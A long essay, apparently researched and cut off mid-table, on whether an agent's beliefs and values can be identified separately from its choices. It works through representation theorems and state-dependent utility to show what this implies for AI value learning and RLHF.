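# Can belief and value be cleanly separated when specifying an AI's objectives?

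## Belief, value and the question of what an AI should be given

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. Its standard account explains a choice by the agent's beliefs, or credences, about how likely things are and the values, or utilities, it assigns to outcomes. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people would want, have mostly adopted this account, and many of them hope to give an AI system human values while leaving it to find out the facts for itself. That plan works only if a designer can identify people's values from what they do and say without including their beliefs.

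### One donation, two explanations

The blog post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who both give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. Both have considered funding AI alignment research instead. They put its chance of success at 0.001% and think success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The expected benefit is therefore equivalent to saving 100,000 lives, fewer than the same money would save through bed nets.

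Later, both switch to alignment research. April now thinks the research has a 10% chance of working. Autumn has not changed her mind about the chances, but moral arguments about the importance of the far future have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives.

| | Chance of success | Worth of success (lives) | Expected worth (lives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before | 0.001% | 10 billion | 100,000 |
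| April, after | 10% | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Autumn, after | 0.001% | 100 trillion | 1 billion |

Only the last column determines where the money goes, so the two donations look the same. Someone who sees just the bank transfers cannot tell which donor changed her view of the facts and which changed her ethics.

Suppose each donor has an assistant that finds solid evidence that the chance of success is 0.001%. This gives April a reason to go back to bed nets, because her expected figure drops to 100,000 lives, and the assistant should tell her at once. Autumn already believed the chance was 0.001%, so her donation should stay where it is. Suppose instead that a trial produces a result that is a hundred times likelier if the research can succeed than if it cannot. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each donor should multiply her odds of success by 100. April's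 probability rises from 10% to about 92%, and her expected figure rises to 9.2 billion lives, close to its maximum of 10 billion. Autumn's probability rises from 0.001% to about 0.1%, and her figure rises to roughly 100 billion. The two donors' expected figures were equal before the trial, but Autumn's is now about eleven times April's.

A commenter under the post made a similar point about a start-up. A founder might find it more comfortable to believe in a 90% chance of making $1 billion than in the accurate 10% chance of making $9 billion. Both have an expected value of $900 million, but they respond differently to new evidence. If the evidence favours success by two to one, the accurate 10% rises to about 18%, which makes the venture worth $1.64 billion. The comfortable 90% rises only to about 95%, and with a $1 billion prize the founder would need a probability of 164% to reach the right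 total. The post also mentions that professional traders deliberately do something like this. They often price financial products as if losses were more likely than they think, because it simplifies the mathematics. This works because they know which numbers they have altered.

### Expected utility and some terms

The rule behind the last column of the table is expected utility. To score an action, list the states the world might be in, multiply the probability of each state by the utility of what the action would lead to in that state, and add up the results:

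EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the action in that state)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the set-up with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. With invented numbers and a 30% chance of rain, her decision looks like this.

| | No rain (P = 0.7) | Rain (P = 0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without umbrella | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| With umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |

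She leaves the umbrella at home. A change in either her beliefs or her values could make her take it. If she comes to think rain is 50% likely, going without scores only 5. If she still thinks it is 30% likely but is getting over a cold, so that a soaking is now worth −10 to her, going without scores 7 − 3 = 4. Someone who only sees her pick up the umbrella can't tell which changed, like the onlooker with the bank transfers.

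In this table, the probabilities belong to states and the utilities to outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of choice on that distinction, which makes belief and value look separate.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent starts from before it takes in some piece of evidence, such as the walker's 30% before she looks at the sky. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. With the utilities in the table, the walker's best policy is to take the umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 40%. A *reward function* plays the role of utility for an agent that acts repeatedly. It assigns numerical scores to states and actions, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), for example, gives each state a number and ranks policies by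 the average reward they earn in the long run.

A *belief-value pair* is a probability function and a utility function that together account for an agent's preferences. The walker has one by stipulation, but for real agents we usually start from preferences and derive the numbers. A *representation theorem* is a proof that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, then one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility for some belief-value pair. A typical axiom is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers C to B and B to A to prefer C to A. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) explains the two best-known cases. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries with known chances and showed that one number per outcome is enough to encode them all. Savage started from preferences between bets whose result depends on an unknown state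 of the world, and derived probabilities as well as utilities. Neither proof requires the agent to do any calculations.

The last term is *identified*. A quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions together fix it uniquely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score 3/4. If Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must score 4. The zero and the unit are free, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but Bangkok's position three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff is identified. This freedom is harmless because both scales lead to the same choice whatever probabilities they are combined with. The freedom in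 the donors' case is more troublesome, because a single figure can be split between probability and utility in different ways, and different splits lead to different advice as soon as the probabilities change.

### Values from people, facts from the machine

In *value learning*, an AI infers what people value from their behaviour or feedback and then pursues it using its own beliefs. The reference entry *Value Learning* credits the idea to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of candidate utility functions instead of one fixed in advance. The agent would assign each function a probability based on its interactions so far, then choose actions by their probability-weighted average utility. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the most far-reaching version, in which the AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then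 maximises it more capably than people can. The aim is to outperform people, which a system that only imitated them could not do. One obvious way to outperform them is to know more about the world.

So the usual plan joins a person's utilities to a machine's probabilities. In symbols, the AI picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P_AI(state) × U_human(outcome of the action in that state)

and P_human, the person's own view of what is likely, appears nowhere in the sum. Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, characterises the typical approach in just this way, as optimising human utility but not by human beliefs.

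The same division appears in the *assistance game*, a mathematical model in which a robot helps a human whose utility function only the human knows. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate the computer scientist Stuart Russell's three principles for it. The robot's only aim is to realise human preferences, it is at first unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The principles do not mention the human's beliefs about the world. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the same basic set-up, in which the human knows the objective and the robot, which at first does not, revises its beliefs about it by watching what the human does.

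Working systems get their values in a similar way, though less explicitly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes approaches based on human preferences as dominant in both the theory and practice of alignment, and the Munich institute IEAI (2026) counts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) among them. In RLHF, a language model writes pairs of answers and a person picks the better answer in each pair. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), the method assumes that people give their preferences rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. But a rater who wrongly believes a drug is safe may rationally prefer the answer that recommends it, and the reward model then scores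 that answer highly. The recorded pick doesn't show that the rater wanted safety and was mistaken about the drug.

The plan therefore requires separating belief from value twice, once when the AI infers the values and again when it combines them with its own probabilities. Suppose an assistant knows that each donor values the research at 1 billion expected lives, and suppose its own estimate of the chance of success, 1%, is better than theirs. If it wrongly assumes that the donors share this estimate, it will conclude that they value success at 100 billion lives, which is ten times too high for April and a thousand times too low for Autumn. When it then multiplies by its own 1%, it gets back the original 1 billion, so its better estimate makes no difference to its advice. If it had inferred the true utilities, it would have told April that the project was worth 100 million lives by her standards,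 and Autumn that it was worth a trillion by hers.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes penicillin for a patient's ear infection. Her intern knows that the patient has had severe allergic reactions to it. If he assumes that the doctor has her facts right, he must conclude that the allergy has gone or that she wants to harm the patient. It is more sensible to infer that she does not know about the allergy, and to ask her. Similarly, an AI that does not allow for mistaken beliefs will treat the bad results of people's mistakes as what they wanted.

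A person's beliefs can mislead an assistant about what she values, even when those beliefs are true. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a woman chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but eats them because she believes they are good for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

### Three questions

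Ordinary talk treats belief and value as two things. A trial could show that April is wrong about the research, but it is hard to think of one that would show that Autumn is wrong about how much the far future matters. Theorists often interpret the probability function P as an agent's degrees of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the mathematics doesn't require this. P could also stand for objective chances, or for the confidence that the evidence warrants. Some philosophers and decision theorists go further and take an agent's probabilities to measure how much it cares about each possible world.

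Whether evidence can distinguish belief from value depends on what counts as evidence. A single donation is not enough. A record of how the donors react to new trials is more informative, provided the observer already assumes that they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule from some reasonable prior. Another commenter under the donor post objected that with a convoluted enough prior, any conclusion is consistent with any evidence. April can also tell people which of her two numbers changed, but they must then decide how far to trust her. Theorems show that an agent's preferences fix a single probability function under some axioms but leave several belief-value pairs equally good under others.

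Value learning assumes that an AI's objective should contain only values. The penicillin case shows why this is appealing, since nobody wants an assistant to act on a doctor's ignorance. Demski asks why an AI should separate a person's beliefs from her preferences only to discard the beliefs. He suggests policy alignment instead, in which the AI does what the person would want given both her beliefs and her values. Steiner (2019) argues in *The AI is the model* that designers should not look for a separate "human values" object. Benavoli and colleagues have their robot learn one overall score for each action, which need not split into a probability and a preference.

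Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two. Belief and value could be distinct in a person's mind even if her behaviour is not enough to tell them apart. Even if evidence could separate them perfectly, she might want her assistant to act on her beliefs rather than its own, perhaps because she cannot check its beliefs. And if probabilities measure how much someone cares about each possible world, then a designer who lets an AI replace them is changing what that person values, while thinking that the AI has only corrected her factual beliefs.

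## Theorems about bets: what choices between acts reveal

A bet might show whether a donor has changed her view of the facts or her ethics, which her donation did not show. Suppose someone promises April and Autumn 100,000 bed nets each if alignment research works, and nothing otherwise, then asks for the fewest guaranteed nets each would accept instead. April puts the chance of success at 10%, so she should accept anything above 10,000. Autumn puts it at 0.001%, so she should accept two. Their answers differ widely even though they made identical donations, because the prize is now nets rather than success itself.

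Between the two world wars, Ramsey and de Finetti proposed measuring belief in this way. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that de Finetti's method works only for people who value every extra dollar equally. Savage extended the method to people with any attitude to risk, as long as that attitude stays the same whatever happens.

The method assumes that a net is worth as much in a world where the research works as in one where it fails. But April might expect successful AI to help wipe out malaria, and so think that nets would do only half as much good in that world. If a net is worth 1 to her when the research fails and 0.5 when it works, the promise is worth 0.1 × 100,000 × 0.5 = 5,000, and each guaranteed net is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. She would then swap the promise for about 5,300 nets, and an observer using the method would conclude that she gives the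 research about a 5.3% chance of working, when she really gives it 10%.

### Savage's theorem

Savage described decisions in terms of states, consequences and acts. A *state* settles everything relevant that the agent is unsure about, a *consequence* is something that can happen to her, and an *act* assigns a consequence to every state. For instance, leaving the umbrella at home assigns a dry walk to the state without rain and a soaking to the state with rain. The agent's preferences are a ranking of all possible acts. This ranking contains more than anyone could learn by watching her, so the limits below apply even to an observer with unlimited data about her choices.

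Savage used bets to get from the ranking to beliefs. If someone would rather win $100 if it rains than win $100 if the home team wins at football, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. Coin tosses can put numbers on her beliefs. Suppose that, for the same $100 prize, she would rather bet on rain than on two heads in a row, but would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on rain. Her probability for rain then lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and bets on longer runs of tosses narrow the range.

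Two of Savage's axioms keep such comparisons consistent. P3 requires that if she prefers one consequence to another, she also prefers it as the prize for any particular event, unless she does not care what she gets if that event occurs. P4 requires that the size of the prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on. If she would rather bet on rain than on a home win when the prize is $100, she must have the same preference when the prize is $5.

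Savage proved that if her ranking satisfies these axioms and a few others, there is a probability function P and a utility function U such that she ranks every act f by the score

Σ P(s) × U(f(s))

where f(s) is the consequence of f in state s. (Savage assumed infinitely many states, which turns the sum into an integral, but later theorems cover finite cases.) The zero and unit of U are free, as usual. The textbook statement of the theorem adds that P is unique, which would mean that choices between acts fully reveal a person's beliefs.

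But P is unique only among probability functions that go with a utility function of this particular form, in which the worth of a consequence is the same in every state. Suppose we allow it to vary, and write U(s, x) for the worth of consequence x in state s. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. Take any other probability function Q that gives every state a positive probability. Then for every act f

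Σ P(s) × U(s, f(s)) = Σ Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × U(s, f(s))

because Q(s) cancels. Now treat the last two factors together as a new utility function, W(s, x) = [P(s)/Q(s)] × U(s, x). The pair Q and W gives every act exactly the same score as P and U, so it produces the same ranking. This works just as well if we start from Savage's own constant U. A person whose preferences satisfy every one of his axioms therefore fits any Q whatsoever, as long as Q rules out none of the states she cares about. Baccelli concludes that an observer can safely infer only one thing about her beliefs. If she cares which prize she gets in some event, she must give that event a positive probability.

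### A wife's bet on her husband's recovery

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) imagines a man paralyzed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological illness. We want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She would enjoy extra money more if he were well enough to share it.

Suppose, for example, that she thinks recovery is 50% likely and that a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers. She is then indifferent between getting $1 if he recovers and $2 if he doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her has to explain this indifference by her beliefs, so he solves P × 1 = (1 − P) × 2 and concludes that she thinks the probability of recovery is 2/3.

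| | The wife | The observer's account of her |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of recovery | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Worth of $1 if he recovers | 2 | 1 |
| Worth of $1 if he does not | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $1 on recovery | 1 | 2/3 |
| Score of $2 on no recovery | 1 | 2/3 |

The observer's scores are all two thirds of hers, so he will correctly predict every other bet she makes, including those she makes after hearing news. Suppose a scan gives a result that is three times as likely if her husband will recover as if he won't. Her probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the observer expects it to rise from 2/3 to 6/7. Both accounts imply that she is now indifferent between $1 on recovery and $6 on no recovery. New trials distinguished April from Autumn only because the comparison with bed nets kept the value of a net fixed.

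The observer's mistake matters when somebody replaces her beliefs, as happens in value learning. Suppose an AI has good evidence that the chance of recovery is 10%, and has to choose for her between $6 on recovery and $1 on no recovery. By her own utilities, the bet on recovery scores 0.1 × 2 × 6 = 1.2 and the other scores 0.9, so the AI should bet on recovery. If it uses the observer's utilities, the bet on recovery scores only 0.6, and it makes the wrong choice even though its probabilities are right and it had predicted her choices perfectly.

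Bets also cannot show that she wants her husband to recover, which is the most important of her values. If we add 1,000 to the worth of everything that happens in the recovery state, every act's score rises by the same amount and the ranking does not change. Her choices between acts reveal what she would do with money in each state, because she cannot choose the state itself.

### State-dependence that bets do and do not expose

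Robert Aumann raised a similar case in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and a decision theorist tries to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Baccelli works through four ways her death might change him, assuming throughout that $x is worth x to him if she lives.

| If she dies, Mr Smith becomes | $x is then worth | His belief that she will live | What Savage's method finds |
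|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent order of likelihood |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same whatever x is | 1/2 | She is certain to live |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | She will live with probability 2/3 |

The cautious husband breaks P4. Suppose he can bet either on his wife's death, which he thinks is 50% likely, or on some 10% event in which she lives. For a prize of $100 he prefers the 10% event, which scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 against 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9 he prefers to bet on her death, which scores 1.5 against 0.9. The ascetic, who would rather not have money if she dies, breaks P3. An observer who saw enough bets would notice either violation.

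The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the observer gets a clear answer with no sign that it is false. The devastated husband's bets resemble those of a political expert in another of Baccelli's examples. She is sure that a certain candidate will win, but thinks the result would be so disastrous that no payment would matter to her afterwards. She therefore won't bet on the candidate, and anyone who relies on her bets will conclude that she expects the candidate to lose. The risk of this mistake is greatest when people care most about the outcome, which is often when others want to know what they think.

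### Constant utility as a convention

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane devised an example that makes it harder to defend the view that a dollar is a natural unit, whose worth we should treat as constant unless we have a reason not to. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives a version in which the exchange rate between dollars and pounds depends on the state. In state A a dollar buys one pound, and in state B it buys only 50 pence.

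Suppose exactly one of A and B will happen, and someone is indifferent between $1 if A happens and $1 if B happens. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases infers that she thinks A and B equally likely. Now suppose a dollar will exchange for £1 if A happens and 50 pence if B happens. An observer who instead assumes that a pound is worth the same to her in both cases infers that she thinks B twice as likely as A, which gives A a probability of 1/3. Both observers respect Savage's axioms and predict all her bets. The two currencies can't both have constant worth, and her choices don't show which, if either, does. An observer could check which currency keeps its purchasing power, but he would then be relying on price data and a guess about what she wants to buy.

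Savage's theory assumes constant utility, meaning that an act that yields the same consequence in every state also yields the same utility in every state. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, argues that this is a convention with no behavioural content, and none of the axioms implies it. P3 and P4 do have behavioural content, as the cautious and ascetic husbands show, but when a ranking satisfies them, no further choice could count for or against constant utility. Karni proves this with the rescaling above, which multiplies the probabilities by any positive function of the state, adjusts them to add up to one, and divides the utilities by the same function. Karni concludes that even if a person's beliefs are probabilities and her choices fit expected utility perfectly, the claim that Savage's P represents those beliefs is "untestable".

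Constant utility can still be a true and reasonable assumption. If a stranger with no interest in football bets on a match, a dollar is surely worth about the same to her whoever wins. Tsakas accepts the assumption in such cases, where we are confident that the person has no stake in the result. But this confidence comes from what we know about her apart from her bets, and people have stakes in most matters they might want an AI's help with.

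Savage conceded in his reply to Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also suggested avoiding it by redescribing the consequences. Mr Smith would then be betting for "$50 and my wife is alive" or "$50 and my wife has died", and could value these differently with the same utility function in every state. But Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all acts, which would now include impossible ones, such as an act that yields "$50 and my wife is alive" in the states where she has died. Baccelli (2015) also objects that this rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study health insurance find it ordinary that the value of money depends on a person's health.

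Another response is to stop trying to separate the two. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that without P4, Savage's other axioms still give a theorem in which each state has its own function for the worth of consequences there, and the agent ranks acts by the total. Each function is in effect a probability already multiplied by a utility, much like the single score that Benavoli and colleagues have their robot learn for each action. These functions are enough to predict what people will choose, but not always to help them. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. It should have the belts redesigned if people find them uncomfortable, but tell people about the risks if they think that only reckless drivers have accidents.

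### Remedies that keep to choices

Baccelli (2015) concludes from Mr Smith's case that if a person cannot influence the events in question, any complete method for identifying her beliefs must use preferences that go beyond choices. The downhearted and devastated husbands are the clearest support for this, because for each of them there is a man with different beliefs and constant utility who would make the same choices. Baccelli adds a harder case, in which $x is worth x, −x, √x and −√x in four different events. The person's preferences in the four events then have so little in common that an observer cannot learn her beliefs by comparing bets across them. Several economists have nonetheless tried to recover beliefs from choices alone.

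Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence the events they bet on, a situation economists call *moral hazard*. Such influence can make beliefs harder to infer. If we pay an archer $100 for missing the target, he will miss on purpose, and we learn little about how good he thinks his aim is. But we can also learn from how people use their influence. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) describes a manager who can move the chance of a promotion in a colleague's team anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4 through a private recommendation. Suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to her if the promotion goes through, and she has no other interest in the promotion. If we offer her a bet that pays $a if it goes through and $b if it does not, she will recommend the promotion whenever 2a is more than b and oppose it whenever 2a is less.

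An observer does not see the recommendation, but he sees a jump in the rate at which she trades b for a. When b is below 2a, she will give up $6 of b for one more dollar of a. When b is above 2a, she will give up only 67 cents. The jump comes where the two results are equally good for her, so $1 with the promotion must be worth as much as $2 without it. Ordinary bets do not provide this comparison between states. The observer can then divide the trading rates by the 2-to-1 ratio of utilities. The rate of 6 becomes odds of 3 to 1 on the promotion, or a probability of 3/4, and the rate of 2/3 becomes odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 1/4.

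Drèze's approach assumes that exerting influence is no burden to the person, or is the same burden whichever way she uses it. It also requires her influence to be varied enough. Drèze and Aldo Rustichini wrote that it is sufficient for her to be able to influence the probability of every state, but Baccelli has a counterexample. Suppose there are three states and she can influence the probability of each, but states 1 and 3 are always equally likely. An observer can instead treat state 1 as one-third as likely as state 3 and adjust the utilities to match, without changing any of his predictions. To rule this out, she must be able to bring about as many independent probability functions as there are states, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

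Baccelli's other objection applies even when the mathematics works. The probabilities that Drèze recovers are the manager's beliefs about what will happen if she pushes one way or the other. Someone who wants to know whether she expects the promotion to go through learns only that she thinks she could make it anything from 25% to 75% likely. Karni's own theory, which assumes that the observer can see the person's actions, also yields probabilities that depend on what she does. It suits someone who learns her cholesterol level, chooses a diet and buys health insurance, but it is no use for beliefs about the weather, or for Mr Smith, who cannot influence the operation.

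Baccelli shows that this simple kind of moral hazard produces the same choices as a certain kind of optimism, so the manager's bets have a second possible explanation. Someone with no influence over the promotion would bet just as the manager does if she thought its chance could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4 and judged each bet by the probability most favorable to it.

Mononen's remedy depends on departures from expected utility like this one, though the main example features a pessimist who is so unsure about her chance of injury that she judges each insurance contract by whichever probability makes it look worst. Suppose she has $50,000 and buys cover that leaves her with $60,000 if she is injured and $45,000 if she stays healthy. If either result were worse for her than the other, she would treat it as certain and adjust her cover to improve it, so an observer can infer that $60,000 with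 an injury is worth the same to her as $45,000 without one. He would learn much less from the same purchase by someone who maximises expected utility, because a high risk of injury or a great need for money when injured would explain it equally well.

Mononen proves that this works for a broad family of preferences if the person's uncertainty is "full-dimensional", which roughly means that she isn't certain of any fixed relation between the probabilities of different states, such as one being exactly twice as likely as another. Her choices then determine both the range of probabilities she considers possible and how gains in one state compare with gains in another. Mononen calls the failure under expected utility a "knife-edge case" because it disappears once preferences depart from expected utility in this way.

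Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* similarly finds that choices can sometimes identify the beliefs of a person who has no influence over events, which qualifies the 2015 conclusion. The result also assumes that the worth of a consequence does not depend on which act produced it, and choices cannot confirm this either. Even then, the observer may not recover belief alone. A pessimist's range of probabilities may be wide because she knows little or because she dislikes uncertainty, and the range he infers from her choices may combine the two. Baccelli finds the problem as unsolvable as before for someone who maximises expected utility. This is awkward for value learning, because the standard account treats such a person as the model of rationality, yet an observer cannot recover her beliefs from her choices.

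Tsakas keeps expected utility but uses bets on something else, called a *proxy*. In the example, the husband is eligible for a drug trial, and the proxy is the treatment he receives. The wife knows that he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo, but not which he received. She cares a great deal about whether he recovers, but once that is settled she has no reason to care which treatment he had. An observer can therefore offer her bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, and separate bets that count only if he does not. Within each set, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, so the usual method works.

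Suppose her bets show that she thinks there is an 80% chance he had the drug if he recovered and a 40% chance if he did not. Her overall probability that he had the drug is 50%, so r, her probability that he recovered, must satisfy 0.8 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.5, which gives r = 25%. These probabilities are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Recovers | Does not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
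| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The 25% includes her hopes for the drug. Without the trial, she would have believed recovery 10% likely, which is the probability in the placebo row (0.05/0.50). Tsakas combines this with an insurance choice, in which she is indifferent about paying a $10,000 premium for a policy that pays out $100,000 if her husband remains paralysed. An observer who assumed that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers would infer that she thinks recovery 90% likely. If she thinks it 10% likely, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he remains paralysed.

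The method uses only bets, but it does not refute Baccelli's conclusion. It assumes that she has no stake in the treatment once she knows the result, that a placebo would leave her view of his chances unchanged, and that she accepts the 50% figure. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can sometimes disprove these assumptions but can never verify them. They are easier to believe than constant utility, and if one proxy looks doubtful, the observer can try another, such as a harmless gene that half of all men carry and that is linked to recovery. Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an assumption they cannot defend with one about a variable they have chosen carefully.

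A small change in her answers can also change the result a lot. If she had said 45% instead of 40% for the case in which he does not recover, the same calculation would put her original belief at just under 6%, not 10%. Tsakas proves a theorem but reports no experiment, and mentions that people's errors in updating their beliefs would need attention before anyone used the method in practice.

### Asking about choices nobody can make

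Karni and David Schmeidler accept that choices are not enough, so they add a second ranking, of lotteries whose prizes combine a state with a sum of money, such as "$50 and he has recovered". Each lottery comes with stated probabilities, so the person can set aside her beliefs about what will happen and consider only how good each combination would be. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) requires both rankings to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and to agree with each other within each state. Together, rankings that meet these conditions yield a subjective probability function and a utility function that may depend on the state.

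In her ordinary bets, the wife treats a dollar paid if her husband recovers as counting for twice as much as a dollar paid if he does not, but we do not know how much of this comes from belief. So we ask her to imagine that a fair coin will decide whether he recovers, and to choose between $1 if he does and $2 if he does not. She is indifferent, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers. This explains the whole difference in her ordinary bets, so she must think recovery and no recovery equally likely. The observer who assumed constant utility would have predicted that she would take the $2.

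The coin question resembles a choice that somebody might face, but the full ranking must also compare lotteries that give recovery different chances. It includes, for example, whether Mr Smith prefers a certain "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to a certain "$0 and the operation has failed". Baccelli (2015) calls such comparisons impossible choices because nobody could offer him both options. An observer therefore has to rely on what he says he prefers.

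If we trust what people tell us, it would be simpler to ask them how likely they think something is, as surveys of expectations do. Baccelli replies that Karni and Schmeidler still get part of their data from real choices, and so recover beliefs that the person is prepared to act on. That is an advantage, but it depends on her ranking imaginary lotteries by the same values that govern her bets. The axiom linking the two rankings tests this only within each state, while the method relies on her comparisons between states.

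For the devastated husband, the second ranking shows that he is indifferent to money if his wife dies, so the observer no longer has to conclude that he thinks her death impossible. But even with both rankings, his bets don't reveal how likely he thinks it is. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler also take a different approach within Savage's framework. They let the probabilities be non-unique and then give reasons from economic theory for selecting one of them, so the theorist chooses P.

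The second ranking does include how much better the wife thinks it would be if her husband recovered, which no set of bets could include. Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory on comparisons of this kind, in which an agent directly ranks propositions such as "he recovers" and "he does not recover".

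## Theorems about propositions: the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation

Jeffrey's theory treats propositions as pieces of news. One proposition ranks above another if the agent would be happier to learn that it is true. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, give the example of Eve, an academic who has sent a paper to a journal. She would rather hear that the journal has accepted it than that the journal has asked for revisions. If she thinks Alice is more likely than Bob to accept the paper, she may also hope that Alice is the one handling it. Eve has nothing left to choose, so a ranking of her acts would leave these preferences out.

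### The value of a piece of news

Suppose Eve thinks the three results are equally likely, and values rejection at 0, revisions at 1/2 and acceptance at 1. A colleague tells her that the editor has made a final decision, which rules out revisions. Acceptance and rejection are still equally likely, so this news is worth 1/2 to her, the same as a request for revisions.

Jeffrey values every proposition in this way, by averaging over the ways it could be true and weighting each by its probability. If A and B cannot both be true, then

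V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The formula becomes simpler if we write Q(E) for P(E) × V(E). Q then adds up over incompatible propositions just as P does, so that Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B), and the value of any proposition is a ratio:

V(E) = Q(E) / P(E)

Savage assigned probabilities to states and utilities to consequences, but Jeffrey assigns both to the same propositions. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains why the value of an outcome then depends on beliefs. One of Savage's own examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. But how good the swim would be depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and how bad the cramp would be depends on how likely she is to drown. The theory assumes that any proposition can be split into more detailed ones, so every value depends partly on beliefs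 about which of those are true.

This is a difficulty for value learning, which needs a list of outcomes whose utilities to humans don't depend on human beliefs. An AI that learns how much someone values a swim also learns something that reflects her beliefs about the risk of cramp. Broome allows that complete possible worlds, which settle every detail, may have values that don't depend on beliefs, but nobody could describe a complete world to her and ask how much she values it.

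The theory has advantages for modelling agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that such an agent can have beliefs about its own actions and need not rank things it considers impossible. Savage's agent must rank even an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use Jeffrey's framework for agents who are still working out what they want. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. They split the proposition "we divide the orange" into more detailed propositions and value each separately.

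### Averaging and impartiality

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which rankings fit Jeffrey's formula, beginning with *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). Bolker's theorem requires the ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy two further axioms. One of these, *averaging*, requires "accepted or rejected" to rank somewhere between "accepted" and "rejected". Bolker's *The Logic of Decision* (1998), notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, describes the original problem as finding every ranking that averages in this way.

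The second axiom, *impartiality*, concerns a test for likelihood. Suppose Eve would be equally happy to learn that Alice has accepted her paper or that Bob has. To find out which she thinks likelier, we combine each with rejection. If she would rather hear "Alice has accepted it or it's been rejected" than "Bob has accepted it or it's been rejected", she must think acceptance by Alice is likelier, because the good result makes up more of the mixed news. Impartiality requires that if two items come out equally likely when combined with rejection, they also do so when combined with anything else that she values differently from them.

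Jeffrey admitted that impartiality was less appealing than averaging and wrote that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome objects that we can explain the test only by assuming that Eve already averages values by probability, which is what the theorem is supposed to derive. But Savage's P4, the axiom that the size of a prize should not matter, has the same fault.

### A second account of Eve

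Bolker proved that a ranking that satisfies the axioms has at least one belief-value pair. It usually has many. Samet and Schmeidler give a second set of numbers that fits Eve's ranking just as well as the first.

| News | First P | First V | Second P | Second V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
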